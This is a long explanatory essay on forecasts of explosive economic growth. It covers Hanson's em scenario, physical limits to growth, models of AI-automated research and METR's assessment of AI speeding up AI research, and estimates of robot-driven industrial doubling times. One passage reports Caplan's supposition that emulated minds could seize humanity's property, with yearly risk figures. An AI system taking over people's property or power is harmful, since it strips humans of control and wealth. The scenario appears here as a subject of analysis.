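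Fast ems would also speed up research in other fields, except where physical processes such as growing crops set the pace. The whole economy would grow faster too, so AI would progress only a little faster when measured in doublings of the economy. Hanson allows that studying ems' brains could at most double the relative pace of AI progress. That would cut ten remaining doublings to five, which a typical em would still experience as five centuries.

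However, much of the em economy's growth would come from making more ems, which doesn't require new ideas. If copying accounted for half of all growth, the economy would double twice for each step of innovation that now accompanies one doubling. Ten steps would then take twenty doublings, or twenty months at one doubling a month. Hanson also expected computer hardware to improve more slowly than in the past.

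The blogger Peter McCluskey found these arguments plausible but weak. In Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), he gives "maybe a 15% chance" that Hanson is basically right about the timing of other AI, given Hanson's assumptions about ems. He objects that Hanson relies on progress in the median subfield. That is reasonable if AI needs success in many subfields, but misleading if one good approach can make the others obsolete, as neural networks were already doing to genetic algorithms. McCluskey also thinks smarter ems could easily more than double the relative speed of AI research, because AI research probably depends more on intelligence than most work does.

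Alexander had similar doubts. He noted that surveys of AI researchers generally put human-level AI less than 50 years away. Hanson set these surveys aside in favor of his own informal conversations, yet relied on a few enthusiastic futurists for the claim that brain emulation might take about a century.

McCluskey considers the book valuable even if ems dominate the world for only one subjective decade. For ems running at 1,000 times human speed, that decade would last less than four days of calendar time.

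### What remains of the argument without ems

Events since 2016 have gone against Hanson's ordering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, almost twice its author's earlier estimate. Neither milestone means that AI can do every human job, but even if these forecasts are decades too early, progress has been much faster than Hanson's two to four centuries.

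Brain emulation is much further behind. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents a map of the complete brain of a male fruit fly. After its release, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games such as Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the Beat Saber video had learned one track and could not play others.

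Alexander had predicted in his review that engineers would build AI before they could copy a brain, just as they had built cars without imitating muscle and airplanes that did not flap their wings.

Hanson's claim that an economy grows much faster once it can copy its workers is the part of his argument that depends least on ems. In his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg writes that this holds for ems and AI alike, because either would let investors turn capital almost directly into labor. The count of doublings in past eras doesn't depend on ems either. Hanson's points about cost and diminishing returns also apply if human-level AI tries to build something more capable, although models of AI improving AI differ on how strong those effects are.

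His separate estimate of ten remaining doublings no longer applies. It covered the period from the first ems to human-level AI built by ordinary methods, and that AI now seems likely to start the fast era rather than end it. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many doublings would separate human-level AI from whatever comes next.

Hanson's subjective centuries are also harder to defend for AI systems than for ems. He could argue that an em society would take many careers' worth of time to change because ems have human minds and habits. AI systems can run fast too, but their developers can retrain or replace them without waiting for a generation to retire. A year of rapid growth might therefore bring much more change than Hanson's thousand years of em life, or much less if humans still made the important decisions.

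### Physical limits on fast growth

Very fast growth has to be brief even if every historical pattern is misleading. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, considered output doubling every 15 years for ten thousand years, which would multiply it by about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so with ten billion people alive today, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at present living standards.

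In *This Can't Go On*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky does the same calculation for growth of 2% a year. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. He finds that growth could continue for at most about 250 years if the economy doubled every year, and for at most 20 years if it doubled every month.

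These figures differ so much because the ceiling is a number of doublings. An economy reaches 10⁷⁰ times its present size after

log₂(10⁷⁰) = 70 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 233 doublings,

however long each of them takes. Even this ceiling is too generous for fast growth. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years wide, so an economy that doubled every month would hit the limit long before its ships could reach more than the nearest stars. The solar system, with about 10⁵⁷ atoms, is a better guide.

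Energy may run out even sooner. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, people would have to cover the whole Earth with solar panels within 400 years and would need the sun's entire output within 1,350 years. Converting these periods into doublings of energy use shows how long faster growth could last.

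| Ceiling | Growth needed to reach it | Doublings | At one a year | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from solar panels covering the Earth | 10,000-fold | 13 | 13 years | 13 months |
| All the energy of the sun | 30-trillion-fold | 45 | 45 years | Under 4 years |
| One person at today's living standard per atom in the solar system | 10⁴⁷ | 156 | 156 years | 13 years |
| One of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy | 10⁷⁰ | 233 | 233 years | 19 years |

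The energy limits apply to output only if energy use doubles whenever output does. Producers could instead get more value from each unit of energy, and settlers could build solar collectors in space. But if monthly growth came mostly from building more computers and machines of today's kind, solar power on Earth would run short in about a year. Hanson, without using this limit, estimated that the em era might last a similar time.

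Economists often object that value doesn't have to use up matter. In Econlib (2009), Caplan imagines a universe containing one person and a virtual reality machine so good that the person is a god inside it. Hanson answers by asking what gambles people would take. If satisfaction rises with the square root of income, a person at subsistence level should give up a guaranteed twentyfold raise, which would bring them to today's average, for a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of living 10¹⁴⁰ times better than subsistence. Hardly anyone would take that bet, which suggests that no experience is worth that much to creatures like us.

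In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries a more generous assumption. He supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a year in which each second is worth as much as everything the world now produces annually. An economy growing 2% a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years, only some 800 years after the original limit. An economy that doubled monthly would take about two years to get from the original limit to the new one. Karnofsky admits that this doesn't prove growth must stop there, but he asks why anyone should expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to continue for another ten thousand years.

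The matter limits prevent monthly doubling from lasting more than about two decades, but they don't show that it would last only a year or two, or that a fast era will happen at all. Center on Long-Term Risk points out that world growth was close to 6% a year in 1965 and had fallen to about 3.5% by 2017, so the fastest growth in history may already be over.

Hanson suggests that a further regime might follow the em era and double output within hours. Growth would then reach its remaining limits very quickly. At one doubling every six hours, 220 doublings would take 55 days.

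### Does such a short era matter?

A brief era could matter partly because of the number of lives it might contain. In Hanson's scenario, as Slate Star Codex summarizes it, trillions of ems would exist within a few years of the first. A trillion ems running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 10¹⁵ subjective years in one calendar year. If 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 40 years each, that is 250 times as many years as all humans have lived so far.

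This comparison assumes that ems are conscious and that their lives are worth counting. Alexander fears that employers would alter ems' minds until they never wanted to do anything but work, and he isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that many of the people we most admire today are workaholics. He also expects breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships to survive because they help people work well. If the fast era ran on AI systems very unlike humans, people would agree even less about whether anyone was experiencing it.

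Biological humans would still experience the era as only a year or two. Hanson's book mostly leaves them out because he thinks very little would happen to them. Caplan calls this bizarre, since on Hanson's own account humans would become fabulously rich almost overnight and stop working.

Humans might also lose everything just as fast. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. Because ems live through millennia in one human year, he argues, the chance would be about 40% a year. That assumes about a hundred em generations a year. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years and ems run at 1,000 times human speed, there would be only 40 generations a year and the risk would be 18%, which is still very high for a single year. Hanson answers that he offers only "a reasonable hope" that humans will keep their wealth, and can say little about what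 happens to them after the em era ends.

In *Finale*, the closing chapter of the book, Hanson reports that some readers of his drafts cared mainly about that later period and were disappointed to read only about the em era. They disagreed with his view that understanding the em era is a good first step toward understanding those that follow. Many others asked why they should care about the lives of people who are not their children or grandchildren. But if the era is as short as Hanson says, that objection is weak for anyone alive when it begins, because a person who is 40 at the start will be 41 or 42 at the end and will have to live with whatever comes next.

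The case for treating a short era as a starting point is strongest if decisions made during it become permanent. *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky's series of posts on Cold Takes, argues that rapid technological progress could soon let people, or their digital descendants, settle the galaxy. Whoever ran that expansion might determine, for billions of years, who governs the settlements and what values they hold. For example, designers could program digital people's virtual worlds to reset whenever society changed in certain ways. On this view, a year or two of fast growth could matter more than all the slower growth before it.

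The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure that influence peaks when growth is fastest. Small changes might spread furthest then, as a pattern on a balloon grows when the balloon inflates. But people might have had more influence in the distant past, when each person was a much larger share of humanity.

The disagreement is about how much of one era survives into the next. The evidence from earlier transitions is mixed. Industrial societies still use the writing and mathematics that farmers invented, but in Hanson's account each new era quickly marginalized the people who kept the old way of life.

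## How many years would AI-automated research need to speed up growth?

Human-level AI now looks more likely than ems to start a fast era, and AI research is one of the first jobs it could take over. Researchers improve AI software by finding better designs, training methods and data. Better software lets the same computers run more AI systems, or more capable ones. If those systems do the research, each improvement adds to the workforce looking for the next one, even without more chips or human researchers.

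Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Automated research keeps speeding up only if the growing workforce more than makes up for this. Forecasters call that case a software intelligence explosion, and they disagree about whether it would take months, years or decades.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

The loop fits in one equation:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+f)

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed stock of computers can do with it. Its growth rate is c · A^f, where c sets the starting pace and the feedback f is the boost that research gets from better AI, minus the drag from ideas becoming harder to find. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^f, so the next doubling takes 2^(−f) times as long.

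Suppose that f is 0.2 and the first doubling takes six months, which means that software starts out improving fourfold a year. The second doubling then takes 5.2 months, the third 4.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into

0.5 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)) ≈ 3.9 years.

The equation has software becoming infinitely good after 3.9 years, much as von Foerster's population curve and Roodman's model of world output reach infinity in a finite time. Software can't become infinitely good, so something the equation leaves out must slow its improvement before then. The early doublings are easier to take literally. The first ten, which make software about a thousand times better, take 2.9 years.

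| Feedback f | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 weeks | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.1 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 5 years | No end |
| −0.1 | 11 months | 7 years | No end |
| −0.2 | 21 months | 10 years | No end |

At f = 0, software keeps doubling every six months. When f is negative, it still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The first four doublings, a sixteenfold improvement, take 1.6 years at f = 0.2 and 2.5 years at f = −0.2, so an observer could easily mistake one case for the other early on.

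The times in the table are also proportional to the length of the first doubling. If automation made research ten times faster on the day it arrived, the 3.9 years would shrink to less than five months.

### Estimating the feedback from past progress

Nobody can observe f directly before AI takes over the research, so forecasters infer it from how quickly human researchers have improved AI. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual measure:

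r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance developers get from a given amount of computing. If it doubled 1.2 times for every doubling of research inputs, r would be 1.2. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies the extra inputs, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles if r is below 1. In Davidson's chart, which holds computing hardware fixed, the accelerating curves shoot upward five to eight months after automation. For that to happen with f = 0.2, the first doubling would have to take only three to four and a half weeks.

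A value of r above 1 doesn't say how long the explosion would take. In the standard model, the growth rate of software is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β), where R is research inputs, λ is how strongly progress responds to them and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model r equals λ/β. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in step with A, so

f = λ − β = λ · (1 − 1/r).

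Suppose again that the first doubling takes six months, and that r is 1.2. If twice the inputs bring twice the progress (λ = 1), f is 0.17 and the doublings finish in 4.6 years. If progress follows the square root rule that Hanson used for research (λ = 0.5), f is 0.08 and they take almost nine years. Forecasters who agree on r can therefore differ by about a factor of two on how long the explosion lasts.

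The estimates of r may also be too high. Many improvements to AI software help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and developers have been making their training runs much larger every year. During a software explosion, computing power would hardly grow, so these improvements would help less. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the new model, which suggests that the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 calculations, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient. Measured in doublings, that gain is about a quarter smaller, which is enough to lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, so that software progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

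Davidson thinks the true correction is small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and computing budgets don't grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

The starting pace is also uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or one doubling every 13 months. Starting from that pace, the example with f = 0.2 would take 8.5 years instead of 3.9. Experiments this small probably miss the improvements that matter most in large models, so the leading companies may well be moving faster. But the results suggest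 that automated researchers would have to find or make better data as well as write better code.

### Estimates of a software-only speed-up

Forecasters first built models of this kind around computing power. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson modeled how better chips, better software and more spending on chips would let AI take over one task after another. He estimated about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in less than three years, and about a 25% chance that this would take less than one year. These estimates are for AI's capabilities, and economic output could lag well behind.

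Davidson and Houlden then looked at software alone in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in a single year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

The recent pace of progress includes gains from more and better chips, and the explosion would have to match those gains through software alone. The estimate depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes over, on r, and on how far software can improve. Limits on software can end an explosion early. With f = 0.2, if software could improve only a hundredfold from today's level, the acceleration would stop after fewer than seven doublings, or about two and a third years.

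### Research sectors that feed one another

AI could help improve more than AI software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modeled a network of research sectors and found two feedback loops that can offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the technological loop, better technology in one sector makes research in another more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty.

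A sector can therefore take part in an explosion that it could never have started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software S and computer chips H progress as follows:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(−0.2) · H^0.3

growth rate of H ∝ H^(−0.2) · S^0.3

Software and chip research would each slow down if the other stood still. If both improve together, the gain of 0.3 from the other sector exceeds the loss of 0.2 from ideas getting harder to find, and the pair accelerates as if f were 0.1. In general, two such sectors accelerate if the product of the gains (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) exceeds the product of the losses (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the gain to chip research from better software were only 0.1, the condition would fail, since 0.3 × 0.1 is 0.03. At 0.15 it would hold, since the product would be 0.045. Near this threshold, a little more automation in one sector can determine whether the whole system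 accelerates.

This helps to explain why Davidson and colleagues need so little automation outside software. Their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years when they assume full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors. A singularity here is the date when growth would make output infinite, as in Roodman's projection for 2047. Like the 3.9 years above, six years is the time by which growth must have become extremely fast or hit a limit that the model leaves out.

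The economy's existing growth could not produce such a short period by itself. In the one-equation model, output that starts growing at 2026's rate of 3.1% would reach infinity in six years only if f were about 5.5, ten times the scale effect that Roodman estimated from history. Software can make up the difference because it already improves severalfold a year, so the result depends heavily on the calibration to AI trends. If growing computing budgets drive those trends more than research does, as in Davidson's example of training runs, the true feedback would be weaker and the date later.

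The six years also start only when AI has fully automated software research. In a February 2026 research note listed on METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa projected that AI research would be 99% automated around 2032. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since published evidence of faster progress, but a forecaster would still have to add the wait for automation to the six years. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, so slow automation of the remaining tasks could delay or prevent the singularity.

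Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about the effect of automating research alone. In a review of growth models, they conclude that self-replicating machines would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automated research would speed this up, but might not transform growth without self-replicating machines. Software is also an input to the machines' replication, but building factories and robots takes longer than copying a program.

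### How many AI researchers can work at once?

These models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. Even all the engineers in the world couldn't do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

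A second team that repeats the work of the first produces nothing of value, since one copy of an idea is enough. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology." In his model, the pace of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

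The outcome then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it lags behind them but still outpaces technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only enough to sustain steady growth, automation can raise the growth rate once but can't keep it rising forever. In the simple equation, a constraint that cut f from 0.2 to 0.1 would stretch the doublings from 3.9 years to 7.5, and a cut to 0.05 would stretch them to almost 15.

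AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. Some steps of a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips can't shorten that wait, although faster ones could. A million AI researchers would also need to find a million different useful things to do and learn from one another's results. AI copies have an advantage over people here, because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of schooling, and share code and logs. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. That jump would shorten the first doublings, but later ones would still depend on how quickly the technology improves.

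He also points to gains that don't depend on adding more AI researchers. The researchers could get smarter over time, and developers could train them to think in more varied ways than they do now. He says that hardly anyone has measured the limits of parallelization, and he doesn't claim that they will delay an explosion. One test would be to give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and see when extra agents start to duplicate work.

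### When the easy improvements run out

Even a well-coordinated team of AI researchers may be unable to find certain ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, a share λ of the apples (not the λ of the earlier formula), while people can reach the whole tree. After spending x_A on the robot and x_H on people, who find apples at rates r_A and r_H, the share of apples still on the tree is

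λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H).

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and the robot can pick, and the second represents the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose the robot can reach half the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. At first, a dollar spent on the robot finds more apples than a dollar spent on people. By the time the robot has picked eight-ninths of the apples within its reach, it has cost a little over a third of what people would have needed to pick as many. From then on, another dollar finds more apples if spent on people.

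The model therefore predicts a one-time jump with each new generation of AI, whereas the usual models predict a lasting acceleration. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the benefit. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by at most the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck.

Much of their evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes through 77 successive records. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21%, while two patches that AI contributed saved about 1% each. In a separate project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped, for a combined gain of 11%. Karpathy said the improvements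 were real and he had missed them, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking.

Each new generation of AI can make improvements that the previous one could not, so a series of jumps might add up to continuing acceleration. The authors measure an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long the tasks it can do would take a human. In their model, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of the time horizon lets agents improve AI enough to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond what AI can do now, which nobody can count in advance. Unlike the fixed f in the simple equation, the feedback could be strong for three years and then weaken, or weaken and then recover.

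### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. A combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

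The index gives a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed it, and only 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other measures of the speed-up give very different numbers. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. From this, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive, a much smaller gain than the increase in code.

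Doubling the pace halves all the times in the table, but f changes only if the pace keeps rising. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

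METR's data cover at most one doubling of the pace of progress, which is not enough to tell whether the speed-up will compound. With f = 0.2, the pace doubles every time software has doubled five times. If the first doubling of the pace took 1.9 years, the second would take about one year and the third about six months. A second doubling that took less time than the first would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

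In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI-run research caused even this speed-up. OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the reason. The likely cause then was large-scale reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, used to make models reason step by step. Anthropic's models show no jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same switch later. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four measures of AI ability rose faster when developers introduced reasoning models. METR also thinks that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up happened once at each company and is weak evidence of how fast a feedback loop would run.

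OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it for particular uses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks breakthroughs in training methods could come in a burst as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

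The apparent sevenfold speedup in OpenAI's research may have been a one-time catch-up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the simpler explanation that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power it already had. Pretraining loss also misses part of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. The loss data would help forecasters estimate the length of an explosion only if loss kept falling at an increasing rate after the catch-up, and ten months is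 too short a period to tell.

METR's assessment comes closest to measuring the feedback, because METR tried to separate AI's share of the speed-up from other causes. To estimate f, researchers would have to repeat the assessment over several generations of models and check whether AI's share produced a larger gain each time.

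## Could the output of the whole economy double within a year?

Developers can copy better AI software onto thousands of chips within days, but a better design for a steel mill produces no steel until someone builds the mill. Even if automated research made AI software a thousand times better in three years, total output would grow only as fast as people or robots could build the factories, machines and power plants to use it. Several researchers have tried to estimate how quickly these could multiply if labor were no longer scarce.

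### How fast capital can copy itself

Capital means the equipment and buildings that people make to produce other things. Today a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets far less than twice the output, because it has nobody to run the extra ones. Robots would remove that obstacle, since factories can make robots too. Growth would then depend on how long capital takes to produce an equal amount of new capital.

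Let p be the value that a dollar of capital produces in a year after paying for materials, s the share of this output that goes into new capital, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate

g = s · p − δ.

Suppose that a robot-run industrial park worth $100 million produces $80 million of machines, buildings and robots a year, while 10% of its capital wears out. If it keeps everything it makes, g is 0.7 and the park doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or almost exactly one year. If half of its output goes to consumers, g falls to 0.3 and doubling takes 2.3 years. (These rates compound continuously, so 0.69 a year is a doubling.)

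However fast it thinks, a smarter AI changes these numbers only if it finds ways to get more output from each dollar of capital and someone then builds the improved capital.

### Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made the most detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of blog posts. He started from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others per dollar of output. He added data on the equipment and buildings that each industry uses and on how fast they wear out. If every industry grows at the same rate g and all output goes back into production, then for each product

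output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use.

Binder calculated the highest g at which this holds for all products at once, and the mix of industries that achieves it. Construction makes up 19.5% of output in that mix, four times its present share, and machinery makes up 17%, sixteen times its present share.

With free labor and today's working hours, g is 0.61 and the economy doubles in 1.1 years. Binder then added more realistic assumptions one at a time, and the table lists the resulting doubling times in years.

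| Assumption added | Today's hours | Around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New capital takes time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The headline result that output doubles roughly every year therefore assumes an economy that reinvests everything. If people consume as much as a standard economic model of saving suggests, output takes more than a year to double in all three cases. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter article for general readers, gives a doubling time of 20 months if half of output is reinvested.

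Replacing workers adds little to these doubling times because Binder expects robots to be cheap. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. In his figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time at today's hours from 1.2 years to 2.1, although he writes that it would make no significant difference.

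The result isn't specific to the United States. In a simpler version of the calculation for 18 rich countries, nearly all had doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years. The exceptions were Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder distrusts.

He calls the estimate conservative because it assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers, and keeps production methods designed around people. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows those methods to change. Companies without employees need no offices or payroll departments. They could also use less durable equipment, since a machine built to last thirty years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill might employ fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it ties up less capital per ton of steel. With these changes, Binder estimates a doubling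 time of four to eight months if everything is reinvested. His allowance for consumption would lengthen this to roughly seven to fifteen months, so doubling within a year is possible without new inventions in manufacturing.

All of these figures measure physical output. Binder does not try to convert them into gross domestic product (GDP), because robots would make manufactured goods very cheap. GDP weights goods by market price, so world GDP could grow much more slowly than the tonnage of steel and machinery.

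### Why the first doubling would be slower

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only once it has the right mix of industries, and today's economy has too many shops and houses and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* illustrates the problem with a small automated sector that starts from nothing. It reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share i of the rest of the economy's output each year. If v is the value of capital needed per dollar of yearly output, the sector becomes as large as the existing economy after

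T = (1/g) · ln(1 + v·g/i)

years. With v = 3 and g = 0.6, T is 4.5 years if investors put 13% of output into the sector, about what the United States now spends on physical capital. If they put in only 0.1%, T is 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less does not even triple the wait, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output.

Binder then modeled 71 industries, keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. In this model, machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity and other utilities grow much more slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital. Binder treats their output as the best single measure of the economy's size. With a 50% saving rate, an average construction delay of half a year and factories running around the clock, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

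If total output followed the same path, this would be a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, because output would double over four years well before it doubled within one year. But the four years begin only when AI and robots can do all the necessary work, and Binder assumes that investors start building immediately. He notes that real investors might hesitate at first, although companies may also have built many of the factories and power plants before the four years begin.

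### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar describe as a rough research note, also covers the years before robots can do everything. They divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms, and doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks.

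The first stage needs no new hardware except phones or other sensors that let an AI watch people work and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that this advice could make the average worker about twice as productive, and that better management could bring the average company up to the level of the best, a threefold gain. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could also take up manual work, doubling that workforce. Multiplied together, these gains come to about tenfold.

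The figure for management is probably too high. Binder, using statistics on American factories, reports that a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of this gap to things AI could fix, such as poor management, and most of the rest to prices, location and measurement error. If better management raised output by a sixth instead of tripling it, the total gain would be less than fivefold.

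For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of robots in two ways. American manufacturers produce about $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Running factories day and night under AI direction might reduce this to a year or less. The second method compares a robot's cost with its earnings. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six laborers, each paid $40,000 a year, pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because building new factories that quickly would be expensive, then shorten it again because AI would make production cheaper to design and manage. Both methods lead them to a year or less, though their more cautious estimate for the real world is "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

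Robots would then get cheaper as factories made more of them. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. That corresponds to a feedback f between 0.2 and 1 in the equation used earlier for AI software. If the first doubling took one year, growth would reach physical limits within about two to eight years.

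They expect all this to start later than the speed-up in AI software. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work, all done on computers, and developers have far more records of how people do them. It should also run more slowly. The cost-effectiveness of AI chips doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI software doubles at least once a year, while robot technology may take up to four years to double in cost-effectiveness. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

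### A one-off jump or a lasting acceleration

The gain from AI-directed labor would end once every worker and company was about as productive as possible. Economists call this a level effect, because output rises to a higher level and then grows at its old rate. Robots that build robots would have a growth effect, with output growing faster for as long as the robots could keep multiplying.

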